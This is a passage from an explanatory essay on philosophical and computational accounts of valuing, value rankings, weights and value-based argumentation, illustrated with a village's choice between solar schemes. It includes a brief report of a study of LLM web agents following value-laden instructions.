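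Kubala illustrates the conditions with opera. People who value going to the opera think it worthwhile, and they may be ecstatic at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* or disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. They also regard these feelings as fitting, unlike someone who is embarrassed to find himself sad at the end of the third act. They give the opera some priority when they plan their week.

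Ana could meet all four conditions for valuing fairness. She believes that fairness is worthwhile, gets angry when a household avoids paying its bill, thinks her anger is justified, and counts an unequal split as a reason against a scheme. Her indifferent neighbour meets only the first condition. Researchers rely on the fourth when they infer people's values from the reasons people write down.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Equality and Tradition*, a review of the book that contains the essay, describes valuing in Scheffler's sense as a distinctive attitude that can't be reduced to desiring something or believing it valuable. Scheffler objected that the rival theories leave out emotional vulnerability. His point applies well to Ana's neighbour, whose lack of anger is much of the reason to doubt that fairness matters to him.

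### Rafael and the football

Kubala accepts that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it, and argues that they can also value something without believing it is valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is not valuable because athletes earn too much for the good they do, fans form artificial rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators mostly waste their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and talks football with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he considers these feelings appropriate. He now meets Scheffler's last three conditions, though he has not judged football to be valuable.

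At first Rafael hasn't noticed the change in himself. Scheffler could say that Rafael is ready to believe in the value of football and would believe in it if he thought about it. Kubala answers that the only evidence for this readiness is how Rafael now feels and behaves, which would make the other three conditions more basic than the belief.

When someone later points out how much Rafael cares about football and asks whether following it is worthwhile, he still says no. Perhaps he values only the excitement of the tournament, which he could consider worthwhile because it brings people together. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament. If he keeps following matches and caring who wins, he probably values football itself.

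Kubala adds the example of a trashy television show that a viewer would be upset to lose, even though he can't name anything valuable about it. If he watched only to relax, he would happily switch to any show that relaxed him more. A critic could still insist that the viewer unconsciously believes the show is valuable, but Kubala sees no reason to think so, apart from a wish to save the theory.

Jahn and Beck report a better reply from Scheffler. He considers the view that believing something valuable is, in part, believing that one's emotional reactions to it are merited. On this view, Rafael does believe football valuable in the relevant sense, despite what he says about overpaid athletes. Scheffler also allows that readers who accept this view could drop the first condition as redundant and keep the other three. Rafael would then be an ordinary case of valuing. But "believing valuable"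 would no longer mean quite what Rafael means when he denies that football is worth anyone's time.

### Barak and the depression

Jahn and Beck think these debates overlook a more basic question. Suppose Barak is a good partner to Abby. He works through tensions with her, shares her ups and downs and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with friends and falls ill. He begins to forget what Abby needs, and they talk about how much he has changed. Eventually he becomes severely depressed and does almost none of the things he used to do for the relationship. If anyone asks, he still says sincerely that he values it.

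Whether Barak still values the relationship depends on what valuing is. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways. On the layer-account, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects. Both accounts imply that Barak valued the relationship at the beginning. By the time of his talk with Abby, it is unclear on the surface-account whether he still does, because he has lost some of the dispositions and kept others. During his depression, the surface-account implies that he no longer values the relationship, but defenders of the layer-account can treat his sincere claim to value it as evidence that he does.

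One might object that Barak's depression only hides his dispositions, which would return if he recovered. Jahn and Beck reply that they count a disposition as present only if the person would respond in their actual circumstances. Readers who dislike this reply can instead imagine that Barak is worn down by life, not clinically ill.

The earlier theories mostly lean towards the layer-account, since Lewis, Smith and Watson each identify valuing with a desire or a judgement. Scheffler is harder to place because he writes that valuing "involves" his four elements, which could mean that they make up valuing or that they typically accompany it. Jahn and Beck conclude that his criticism of the belief theories partly fails, because a defender of the layer-account can agree that emotions matter as effects of valuing.

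Jahn and Beck leave the choice between the accounts open and expect it to depend on what people want the concept for. Treating a value as a hidden mental state could explain behaviour more deeply, while treating it as a pattern of dispositions gives a better idea of how someone will behave when it matters. The surface-account also encourages self-examination, since Ana couldn't establish that she values fairness just by sincerely saying so. But someone who adopts the surface-account because she prizes self-examination might apply it to herself and discover that she doesn't value self-examination.

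Each account has a drawback in explaining choices. If valuing fairness partly consists in choosing fair options, then "Ana chose the shared scheme because she values fairness" places her choice in a pattern but doesn't identify a separate cause. The layer-account does identify one, but it allows people to hold values that almost never show in what they do.

### Valuing a friend and holding a standard

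Most of these examples concern particular things or activities, such as a relationship, opera or football. Fairness is different because Ana uses it to judge other things. She can value her friendship with Carla without having a view on friendship in general, and someone with no friends can still hold friendship as an ideal. If Carla moved away, Ana would lose something she values but would still hold the same values.

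The two also seem to need different kinds of justification. In his part of Smith and colleagues' symposium, Smith borrows the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. They could have explained why they fought by listing what they loved about the city. If asked why they loved those things and not the attractions of Berlin, they could have said that they grew up in Leningrad. They needed no better reason, and it would have been absurd to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin.

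Smith thinks people who fight for liberty and justice believe that justice deserves their devotion, and would be disturbed to learn that they cared about it only because of where and how they grew up. Foot saw nothing wrong with thinking of moral people as volunteers who simply love liberty and truth. Smith replies that their disapproval of people who don't care about justice would then make no more sense than a Leningrader's disapproval of Berliners. His argument concerns moral values, so it may not extend to every abstract value. Someone who lives for novelty and excitement can easily accept that this preference is a matter of temperament.

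Smith's belief theory suits fairness better than it suits friendship, because holding a standard seems to involve thinking that it has some claim on people. Watson's theory fits too, since he explicitly counts principles among a person's values. Lewis's formula fits less easily, because Ana's desires are mostly for particular things, such as equal bills or a fair rota. "Desiring to desire fairness" therefore has to mean wanting to be someone who cares whether arrangements are fair, whatever those arrangements are.

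Scheffler's conditions can apply to ideals as well as to things and people, but the emotions involved are usually responses to particular cases rather than to the ideal itself. An operagoer responds to operas, while Ana seldom has feelings about fairness as such and responds instead to a dodged bill or a rigged vote. To value fairness, and not just her own village's solar scheme, she also has to respond to many sorts of cases. Jahn and Beck's example of valuing nature, which would describe Carla, has this wider range. It includes being disposed to support policies that protect nature, to feel sad at seeing parts of it destroyed, and to consider its interests when deciding how to live.

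Rafael's case is harder to reproduce with an abstract value. It is hard to imagine Ana getting angry at unfairness, thinking her anger justified and voting accordingly, while denying that fairness is worth anything. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir, 2020) describes a closer case, someone who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Neatness is a standard that applies to kitchens, desks and gardens alike, so a person can apparently live by a standard while doubting its worth. But this person may still believe that neatness has a little value, which is all that Scheffler's first condition requires.

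### Valuing one thing more than another

Ana and Ben both value fairness and self-determination, but to different degrees. A theory of valuing that covered only whether a person holds each value could not describe this difference.

Watson's theory allows a person to value some things more than others. He notes that "what one most wants" can mean either what a person desires most strongly or what the person values most, and that the two may differ. Ana may want the new coat more strongly than she wants to pay her share, and still value paying her share more. So the order of her values can't be a ranking of her desires by strength.

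Desires about desires also vary in strength, but Lewis's formula leaves it unclear whether how much a person values something depends on how strongly they want to desire it or on how strong a desire they want to have. Ana might want very much to have a mild liking for opera, and want only slightly to be a passionate campaigner for fairness. She values opera more on the first reading and fairness more on the second.

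It is easy to confuse how sure a person is that something matters with how much she believes it matters. Ana can be completely sure that punctuality matters a little, and less sure that self-determination matters a great deal. Smith's theory can order her values only if her beliefs are about how much things matter, such as the belief that fairness gives her stronger reasons than self-determination does.

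Sayre-McCord and Smith add that beliefs and desires vary in stability as well as strength. They describe a mother who is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few results could change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son. Sayre-McCord and Smith regard only the stable beliefs as characteristic of a person, even when, as with this mother, the beliefs are stable because the person ignores the evidence. By analogy, if Ana was convinced during one heated meeting that fairness comes first, but not before or after it, that conviction would be a poor guide to her value system.

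Dispositions come in degrees too, and Jahn and Beck mention that defenders of the surface-account may disagree about whether valuing does. Even if it does, having more of the dispositions isn't the same as giving something more importance. Someone could have every disposition that goes with caring slightly about punctuality. Scheffler's conditions raise another problem, because a person's feelings and reasoning may support different orderings. Ben may get angrier about unfairness than about interference, yet regularly give self-determination more weight when he has to choose between it and fairness. If an ordering is meant to help explain choices, the weight he gives each value in deliberation seems the better guide.

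None of these theories guarantees that everyone has a complete ordering of their values. Watson expected some people to face conflicts they can't resolve and questions they don't know how to answer. Ana could meet all four of Scheffler's conditions for valuing both fairness and care for nature and still be unable to tell Carla which comes first.

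## A value system as an ordering of values

Ana and Ben hold the same values but order them differently. Rokeach's 1973 definition of a value system, which Tomasi quotes, allows for this because it treats a value system as an enduring organisation of beliefs about what is desirable "along a continuum of relative importance".

The word "continuum" implies distances between values as well as an order. Ana might put fairness far above care for nature, and care for nature only just above self-determination. In Rokeach's own survey, people ranked values, so their answers didn't show how far apart the values were.

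In his proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz lists as one feature of values that they are "ordered by importance relative to one another". Strictly speaking, this is a feature of a set of values as some person or culture holds it, rather than of any single value. Fairness may come first for Ana and second for Ben, and it would be the same value if nobody had ever compared it with another. Schwartz's next point is easier to accept: the ordered set forms a system of priorities, and such systems can characterise both individuals and cultures.

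### Hierarchies in the New Rhetoric

The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca came to the ordering of values by studying how speakers persuade audiences. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), they observed that many audiences share most values. They concluded that how a particular audience ranks values characterises it more than which values it accepts. A speaker who praised fairness at the village meeting would please both Ana and Ben, but to predict their votes he would need to know which values each ranks above it.

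People have to rank their values because they can't always pursue them all at once. When two values they accept conflict, they use the ranking to decide which one to sacrifice. They still care about the value they sacrifice, as Erasmus did about justice when he preferred an unjust peace to a just war. ICAR's *Values 1*, a reference entry on the New Rhetoric, contrasts this with disagreement about facts. If two factual claims contradict each other, people can discard the false one, but conflicting value judgements can both have good arguments behind them, so people can only rank the values involved.

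Scholars' values can conflict when they choose what to study, because the most certain knowledge is not always the most important. Isocrates thought it better to have a reasonable opinion about useful matters than exact knowledge of useless ones. Researchers who count words in texts have the same problem, since they can be certain how often a word occurs and still have learned something trivial.

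Value hierarchies often remain unstated until someone challenges them. People then defend them with very general premises, which Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call loci. One is that whatever is useful more of the time is better. Aristotle used it to put justice above courage, because courage is useful only on some occasions. He added that if everyone were just, nobody would need courage, whereas a world of brave people would still need justice.

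Many loci have an opposite that is also reasonable to hold. Some people prize what lasts, for instance, and others what is rare and fleeting. Ana might argue that fairness matters more because it affects every household. Ben might reply that a household that gives up control of its own roof may never get it back. Both are using a recognised kind of argument, and neither has to reject the other's value. As ICAR explains, Perelman had hoped to find a logic of value judgements, but concluded that there was none and that nobody could calculate the proper hierarchy.

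Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca took their evidence from speeches, literature and philosophy, and did not survey audiences. They recognised that the most widely accepted values owe much of their appeal to being vague. Nearly everyone accepts "fairness", but fewer accept "equal payments for every household". Their claim is therefore most plausible for values in the abstract, though even there it has exceptions. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that the firefighters they worked with in Costa Rica had categorically different values from those in Catalonia.

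### A formal definition

Liscio and colleagues define a value system as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, adapting earlier work by the computer scientist Marc Serramia and others. V is a non-empty set of values, and R is one person's ranking of them. In their study of energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, V contained cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They used the same five values for every resident, so residents' value systems could differ only in how they ranked the values.

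R is a relation between pairs of values, where *a* ≽ *b* means that *a* is at least as important to the person as *b*. Liscio and colleagues read the symbol as "more preferred", but "at least as important" is more exact because they allow ties. They require R to be reflexive, transitive and total. If Ana puts fairness first, care for nature second and self-determination third, then fairness ≽ care for nature ≽ self-determination.

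Ana's ranking is reflexive, meaning that each value is at least as important to her as itself. This is true of everyone's ranking, because the basic relation is "at least as important as" rather than "more important than".

Transitivity requires that if fairness is at least as important to Ana as care for nature, and care for nature is at least as important as self-determination, then fairness is at least as important as self-determination. Without it, she might put fairness above nature when she thinks about bills, nature above self-determination when she thinks about roofs, and self-determination above fairness when she thinks about a meddlesome neighbour. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but together they form a circle in which no value ranks highest. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca noticed that someone can put A above B and B above C on different grounds, or on no grounds at all,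 which may be how such circles arise.

The ranking is total if, for any two of her values *a* and *b*, Ana considers at least one to be at least as important as the other. If each is at least as important as the other, the values tie, which Liscio and colleagues write as *a* ∼ *b*. If only *a* is at least as important as *b*, then *a* is strictly more important, written *a* ≻ *b*. A total ranking therefore allows ties, but Ana must have a view on how every two values compare.

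Liscio and colleagues chose total orders, which rank every value against every other, as a first step because it is difficult to combine many people's partial orders fairly. They accept that a person might consider some values incomparable, and their choice doesn't depend on settling the philosophical question of whether all values can be compared.

People who rank a ready-made list also have to place values they may not hold. If Ben didn't value fairness at all, he would still have to rank it, presumably last. An observer couldn't then tell whether fairness mattered to him less than the other values or not at all. Schwartz's rating scale avoids this problem because respondents can mark a value as unimportant or say that they oppose it.

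### How many orderings there are

Three values can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Six of these rankings have no ties, because any of the three values can come first and either of the other two can come second. In another three, two values tie for first, and in three more, two values tie for last. In the remaining one, all three values tie.

The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of values. The five values in the Dutch study allow 541 rankings, including those with ties. Ten values, the number on Schwartz's original list, allow 3,628,800 rankings without ties and more than 102 million if ties are included. Each of Rokeach's two lists of 18 values allows about 6.4 quadrillion rankings without ties.

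People who share a short list of values can therefore still disagree in many ways about their order. But if Schwartz's circle is right, people who put power near the top will tend to put universalism near the bottom, so many of the 3,628,800 possible rankings should be rare. Many others differ only in which value comes seventh and which eighth, and this will seldom affect what anyone does.

### Ranks, weights and other forms

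"Fairness comes first" could describe several different kinds of ordering. The table shows what Ana's might look like in each.

| Form | Ana's ordering |
|---|---|
| Ranks | Fairness first, care for nature second, self-determination third |
| Weights | Fairness 0.5, care for nature 0.3, self-determination 0.2 |
| Lexical priority | Care for nature counts only between equally fair options, and self-determination only if those options are also equally good for nature |
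| Partial order | Fairness above the other two values, which she has not compared with each other |
| Order that depends on context | Fairness first in village affairs, self-determination first when her children choose a career |

Weights carry more information than ranks. If Ana's weights were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, her values would be in the same order as in the table, but care for nature and self-determination together would count for only a quarter as much as fairness. With the weights in the table, the two together count for as much as fairness.

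The meaning of a weight depends on the scale used to score the value. Suppose researchers score each solar scheme from 0 to 10 for fairness but from 0 to 1 for self-determination. If they give the two values equal weights, fairness will usually affect the result much more, although nobody has judged it more important. To compare Ana's weights with Ben's, researchers have to use the same scales for both.

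Someone who knows only Ana's ranking can use a rule to turn it into weights, but the rule then determines the distances between them. One rule gives the lowest value a weight of 1 and each higher value one more than the combined weight of all those below it. Ana's weights would then be 4, 2 and 1, so fairness would outweigh the other two values together. A simpler rule, which fits her ranking equally well, would give 3, 2 and 1, so fairness would only equal the other two combined.

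Under lexical priority, no gain in a lower value can make up for a loss in a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. If Ana's ordering were lexical, she would choose a slightly fairer scheme even if it left households much less free. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca describe hierarchies with a similar structure, in which a second principle orders whatever the first leaves unordered. For example, one could rank animal genera by one principle and the species within each genus by another.

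Weights can sometimes imitate lexical priority. If every scheme either serves a value completely or doesn't serve it at all, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always give the same result as a lexical ordering, because a fair scheme scores at least 4 and an unfair one at most 3. This stops working once schemes can be slightly more or less fair, because a large gain in freedom can then outweigh a tiny loss of fairness. People who say that fairness comes first probably seldom mean that no gain in other values could justify even a tiny loss of fairness, so their words alone are not enough evidence that they order their values lexically.

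A partial order can leave two values unranked when a person hasn't compared them or can't. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) used a partial order to help authorities choose rules that fit a society's values. They draw the value system as a diagram with a point for each value. An arrow runs from a more important value to a less important one, and a plain line joins two values of equal importance. Serramia and colleagues call two values incomparable if no path connects them, meaning that the authority cannot tell which matters more or whether they matter equally.

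A tie and a gap have different consequences when Ana considers a third value, such as security. If care for nature and self-determination tie, and she puts security above care for nature, she must also put it above self-determination. If she has never compared care for nature with self-determination, she can put security above one of them and have no view about how it compares with the other. Allowing gaps as well as ties raises the number of possible orderings of three values from 13 to 29. Anyone who has to calculate with an ordering that contains gaps must either leave some decisions open or fill in the missing comparisons arbitrarily.

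### Orderings that change with context

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) let a value's importance and meaning vary with context. They represent a value such as fairness as a taxonomy, a branching diagram with the general idea at the top, more specific versions below, and conditions that a computer can check at the bottom. Each part of the diagram can have its own importance, given as either a number or a place in a total or partial order.

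Osman and d'Inverno give the example of uHelp, an app that people use to find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want anyone to keep asking for help without offering it. This didn't suit volunteers who supported older people, since the older people mostly needed help and did not volunteer. That community understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno illustrate this by giving even sharing an importance of 0.9 and balanced give and take an importance of 0. They imagine the single mothers later adopting both ideas, with 0.8 for give and take and 0.7 for even sharing.

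Osman and d'Inverno propose calculating the importance of fairness as a whole by taking a simple average of the importance of its more specific versions, which gives 0.75 for the single mothers. Oddly, this can make fairness seem less important to people because they have begun to care about another form of it. If the mothers decided that fair rewards also mattered somewhat, with an importance of 0.3, the average would fall to 0.6.

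Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that their emphasis on context departs from Schwartz's idea that values hold across situations. Some dependence on context is plausible. If Ana puts fairness first in village affairs and self-determination first when her children choose a career, a single ordering would be wrong about one of them. But an observer who can assume a new ordering for every occasion can account for any choice, and learns nothing from the ordering beyond what the choice already showed. Context-dependent orderings are more useful if the observer specifies in advance which contexts count as different.

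### Ordering options instead of values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat a value system as a ranking of options instead of values. They start with a grounding, which is one ranking of the options for each value. In the village, the ranking for fairness puts option A above option B, and the ranking for self-determination puts B above A. The person derives an overall ranking from these, which the paper represents as a weighted sum of each option's scores on the different values, with positive weights that add up to 1.

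People who share a value system in this sense, as Ana and Carla do on the solar vote, may disagree when a new option appears. Suppose option A scores 1 for fairness and 0 for self-determination, and option B scores the reverse. Ana gives fairness a weight of 0.6 and her sister gives it 0.9, and each gives the remaining weight to self-determination. Both rank A above B, so they have the same value system.

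Now suppose someone proposes option C, which scores 0.7 on both values. Ana puts C first, because it scores 0.7 overall and A scores 0.6. Her sister still puts A first, because for her A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.7. The sisters now have different value systems, although neither has changed her mind about how much fairness matters.

Defining a value system as an ordering of options suits researchers who want to predict choices among known options, since people can easily say which of two options they prefer. It is less suited to explaining how someone's priorities carry over from one decision to another. The difference between ordering options and ordering values shrinks as the options become more varied, because fewer sets of weights on the values then produce the same ranking. But an ordering of options is still a preference, even when researchers know which values it comes from.

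### What "more important" means

If Ana says that fairness is more important to her than security, she may mean that she feels more strongly about it, that she judges it to be a stronger reason, or that she usually acts on it when the two conflict. Feeling and judgement can differ, as when Ben gets angrier about unfairness but judges self-determination to be the stronger reason.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca draw a similar distinction. They note that audiences hold some values more intensely than others and usually also accept principles for grading them.

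A value can also decide a choice without being the more important one. Ana might choose an electricity contract that is much more reliable than its rival but slightly less fair. She chooses security over fairness because so little fairness is at stake, and she would have refused the contract if it had doubled her neighbours' bills. People also sometimes act against their own judgement, as Watson's kleptomaniacs do.

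Liscio and colleagues describe someone who supports a subsidy that other people associate with sustainability, but who explains the choice entirely in terms of economic efficiency. The choice suggests one ordering of values and the stated reasons suggest another. A researcher or a computer program may have misread the reasons, the person may have a different idea of which values the subsidy serves, or the person may not act in line with their values.

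Liscio and colleagues propose methods for combining people's choices with their stated reasons, giving priority to the reasons when the two conflict. This follows Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. In effect, one value counts as more important than another if the person judges it weightier. But written reasons are imperfect evidence of judgement, since people may leave out considerations that embarrass them. The simplest method in the study counts how many of a resident's explanations mention each value, but someone can mention cost in every answer without giving it much weight.

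How researchers define importance also affects what they can discover. If the "more important" of two values meant the one a person usually acts on when they conflict, people would by definition tend to act on their most important values, and no study could show otherwise. To test whether value orderings influence behaviour, researchers need a definition of importance that doesn't include behaviour.

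### Ranking values and ranking preferences

People can rank their own preferences as well as their values. On wet mornings Carla prefers driving to taking the bus, but she wishes she preferred the bus. Frankfurt called such desires about desires second-order desires. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed the related idea of a meta-ranking, which is a ranking of preference rankings. Carla's meta-ranking puts preferring the bus above her actual preference for driving.

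Sen was criticising economists who describe each person with a single preference ranking and expect it to represent both the person's interests and their choices. A single ranking cannot express Carla's view that a different ranking would be morally better than the one she acts on. A meta-ranking can also express more than a single wish to have a different ranking. If Carla could drive, cycle or take the bus, she could have any of 13 rankings, counting ties, and she could compare any of them with the others.

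A value ordering ranks standards such as care for nature and comfort. It may explain a person's meta-ranking, which is a ranking of the preferences they could have. Carla puts care for nature above comfort and believes that buses pollute less than cars, so she thinks it would be better to prefer the bus. But a colleague who cares little about nature could have the same meta-ranking because he wants to save money on petrol.

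The two kinds of ranking are formally similar. If the grounding of each value is a ranking of options, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose, then anyone who orders values is also ordering rankings. But the ranking for fairness compares the solar schemes in only one respect, whereas Sen's meta-rankings compare overall rankings that a person could use to make a choice. Ana puts fairness above her other values, but she wouldn't want to choose a scheme by fairness alone. The preference ranking she would most like to have also takes account of care for nature and self-determination, and it may differ from the ranking for any one of her values.

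## How an ordering of values leads to a choice

Ana's ranking of her values doesn't include anything about solar schemes, so nobody could work out her vote from it alone. She also needs a grounding, which is an account of how far each scheme serves or harms each value, and a rule for combining the values when different schemes serve different values best. People with the same ranking can vote differently if their groundings or rules differ.

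### Scoring the two schemes

Suppose the villagers score both schemes from 0 to 10 on three values.

| Scheme | Fairness | Self-determination | Care for nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared, equal payments | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B: each household decides | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Ana put care for nature second in earlier examples. Suppose here that she ranks fairness first, self-determination second and care for nature third, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her rule is to multiply each score by the weight of the value and add up the results:

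- A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.3
- B: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.6

She votes for A. If her weights were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 instead, she would still rank her values in the same order, but A would score 5.72 and B 5.96, so she would vote for B.

The schemes score the same for nature, so Ana's choice depends on the other two values. A scores 5 points higher on fairness, and B scores 6 points higher on self-determination. Ana therefore chooses A if her weight for fairness is more than 6/5, or 1.2, times her weight for self-determination. It is about 1.67 times as large with the original weights, so she chooses A, and about 1.06 times as large with the closer weights, so she chooses B.

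Ben's ranking does settle his vote. He puts self-determination above fairness, and B's lead on self-determination is larger than A's lead on fairness, so he chooses B whatever his exact weights are.

A simple test shows whether a ranking is enough to settle the choice. The test adds up each scheme's scores one value at a time, starting with the most important. If one scheme's running total is never behind the other's, that scheme can't lose under any weights that fit the ranking. If Ben puts fairness second, B's totals are 8, 12 and 18, and A's are 2, 11 and 17, so B leads throughout. In Ana's order, A leads by 9 to 4 but then trails by 11 to 12 and 17 to 18, so her vote depends on her weights. The test works because any weights that fit a ranking of three values are a blend of three cases: all the weight on the top value, equal weight on the top two, and equal weight on all three.

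An observer could guess Ana's weights from her ranking, using either the rule that gives 4, 2 and 1 or the rule that gives 3, 2 and 1. With either rule, the observer would predict a vote for A, and would be wrong if Ana's real weights were the ones that are closer together.

If Ana gave fairness lexical priority, she wouldn't need weights to decide, and would choose A because it is fairer.

The size of the difference between the options' scores matters too. Suppose the villagers learn that A's equal payments exclude a maintenance charge that falls mostly on poorer households, and they cut its fairness score from 9 to 5. With Ana's original weights, A now gets 4.3 and B still gets 5.6, so she switches to B. Fairness is as important to her as before, but A is now only 1 point fairer than B, and she would have to weight fairness more than six times as heavily as self-determination to still choose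 A. Under lexical priority she would still choose A, because it is 1 point fairer.

### Where the scores come from

Each score depends on both what a person believes the scheme would do and how they interpret the value. A neighbour with Ana's original weights who thinks richer households should pay more might give A only 5 for fairness from the start, and so vote for B.

Whether two values conflict can depend on the options. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopper who values both frugality and quality. If a flimsy plastic table costs $100 and a sturdy wooden one costs $200, she has to give up some of one value to get more of the other. If the shop then halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both, though her values and their order haven't changed. Chhogyal and colleagues think a few pairs of values conflict whatever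 the options are, such as a free market economy and a regulated one.

A grounding can sometimes produce a choice without any ranking of values. In *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021), one situation is at least as good as another for a person if it satisfies every value of theirs that the other satisfies. Suppose scheme A satisfies fairness and care for nature, while scheme B satisfies self-determination and care for nature. Each satisfies a value that the other doesn't, so the rule leaves them incomparable, and Ana could rationally choose either. A third scheme that satisfied all three values would be better than both. The ranking therefore matters only when each option satisfies one of Ana's values that the other doesn't.

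People who delegate a task also delegate some of the work of grounding their values in concrete choices. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested this with four web agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate websites. The agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, carried out 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight, on replicas of real sites. Some instructions named a value, such as tradition or frugality, and others named a concrete preference, such as vegan food or cost savings. In the 427 valid runs, agents given a value tended to interpret it, for example by looking for family-owned cafés to serve tradition, and to search more widely. Agents given a preference more often went straight to a matching filter or search term. Discount badges often overrode both kinds of instruction. In the headphones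 task, agents told to be frugal chose the first item with a badge even when comparable items without one were cheaper. Each instruction contained only one value or preference, so the experiment did not test how agents order several values.

### Swing weights

If a neighbour asks Ana how important fairness is compared with self-determination, she might say "somewhat more important" without thinking of any particular scheme. Turning that answer into a weight would be risky, because it leaves out how much of each value is at stake. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make complicated choices, avoid this problem by asking how important each swing is. A swing is the change from the worst level of a value among the options to the best. This method, called swing weighting, belongs to the tradition of multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in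 *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

An analyst would ask Ana to imagine a scheme with the worst scores on offer, 4 for fairness, 2 for self-determination and 6 for nature, and to choose one score to raise to the best on offer. Suppose she chooses to raise fairness from 4 to 9. That increase, or swing, gets 100 points, and she then rates the swing in self-determination, from 2 to 8, against it. If she gives it 72, dividing each rating by their total produces weights of about 0.58 for fairness and 0.42 for self-determination. A has the best fairness score and the worst self-determination score, and B has the reverse, so A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.42.

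These ratings match Ana's original weights. Five points of fairness at 0.5 each are worth 2.5, and six points of self-determination at 0.3 each are worth 1.8, which is 72 per cent of 2.5. With the closer weights, Ana would give 100 points to the swing in self-determination and about 88 to the swing in fairness. If A's fairness score fell to 5, the fairness swing would run only from 4 to 5. Even with her original weights, Ana would then rate it at about 28, against 100 for self-determination.

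Care for nature gets a swing weight of zero because the schemes don't differ on it, though Ana may still care deeply about nature. Swing weights describe the importance of particular differences between options, so an observer would be wrong to treat them as her value system.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a gain in one value is worth the same whatever happens to the others. But Ana might see little good in leaving households free to choose if the costs fell very unfairly, and value that freedom highly if they were shared fairly. No single weight for self-determination could express this. Keeney and Raiffa set out conditions under which adding is legitimate and give other formulas for when it isn't.

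### Arguments and audiences

People at a village meeting are more likely to argue than to multiply scores. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), the computer scientist Bench-Capon proposed a model that works directly with their arguments. It builds on Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks, each of which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. In Dung's theory, a person can accept an argument if the other arguments they accept defend it against every attack.

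This works well for disputes about facts but often doesn't help with decisions. "Choose A because it is fair" and "choose B because it leaves households free" attack each other, since the village can't do both. Each argument can defend itself by attacking the other, so Dung's theory allows a person to accept either one but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Bench-Capon adds three things: a set of values, the value that each argument promotes, and a set of audiences. He takes the idea of an audience from Perelman and defines it as an ordering of the values. Two people with the same ordering belong to the same audience, even if they have never met. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. Otherwise it succeeds, and Bench-Capon then says that the attacker *defeats* the other argument. If val(X) is the value that argument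 X promotes:

X defeats Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

For Ana, the argument from fairness defeats the argument from freedom, and the attack in the other direction fails. For Ben it is the other way round, and neither has to find a mistake in the other's reasoning. An attack between two arguments that promote the same value always succeeds, because no audience can rank a value above itself.

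*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, who have to get to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more comfortable. Both want to be in Paris, but the two ways of getting there promote different values. But if there is a rail strike, Katie can't take the train, no matter how highly she ranks comfort. Bench-Capon and Atkinson handle this by assigning factual arguments the value of truth, which every audience must rank first.

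The procedure for finding which arguments an audience accepts starts by removing every attack that fails. It then accepts every argument with no remaining attacker, discards the arguments these defeat, and repeats these two steps with what is left. Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one set of accepted arguments, provided that no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. In any other circle, an argument for a lower-ranked value attacks an argument for a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the circle.

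To use the model, someone still has to decide which value each argument promotes. In their 2021 survey *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a standard form for this: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, to bring about new circumstances, which achieve a goal that promotes a value. They list 17 questions an opponent can use to attack such an argument. Ben could ask whether equal payments really promote fairness, whether another scheme would promote it as well, or whether A has a side effect that harms some other value. Only some of the questions concern the order of Ana's values.

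### Hal and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example is a case that the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he enters the house of another diabetic, Carla (not Ana's neighbour), and uses some of her insulin while she is out. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

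The argument from ownership attacks the argument from necessity, the argument from compensation attacks the one from ownership, and the argument from poverty attacks the one from compensation.

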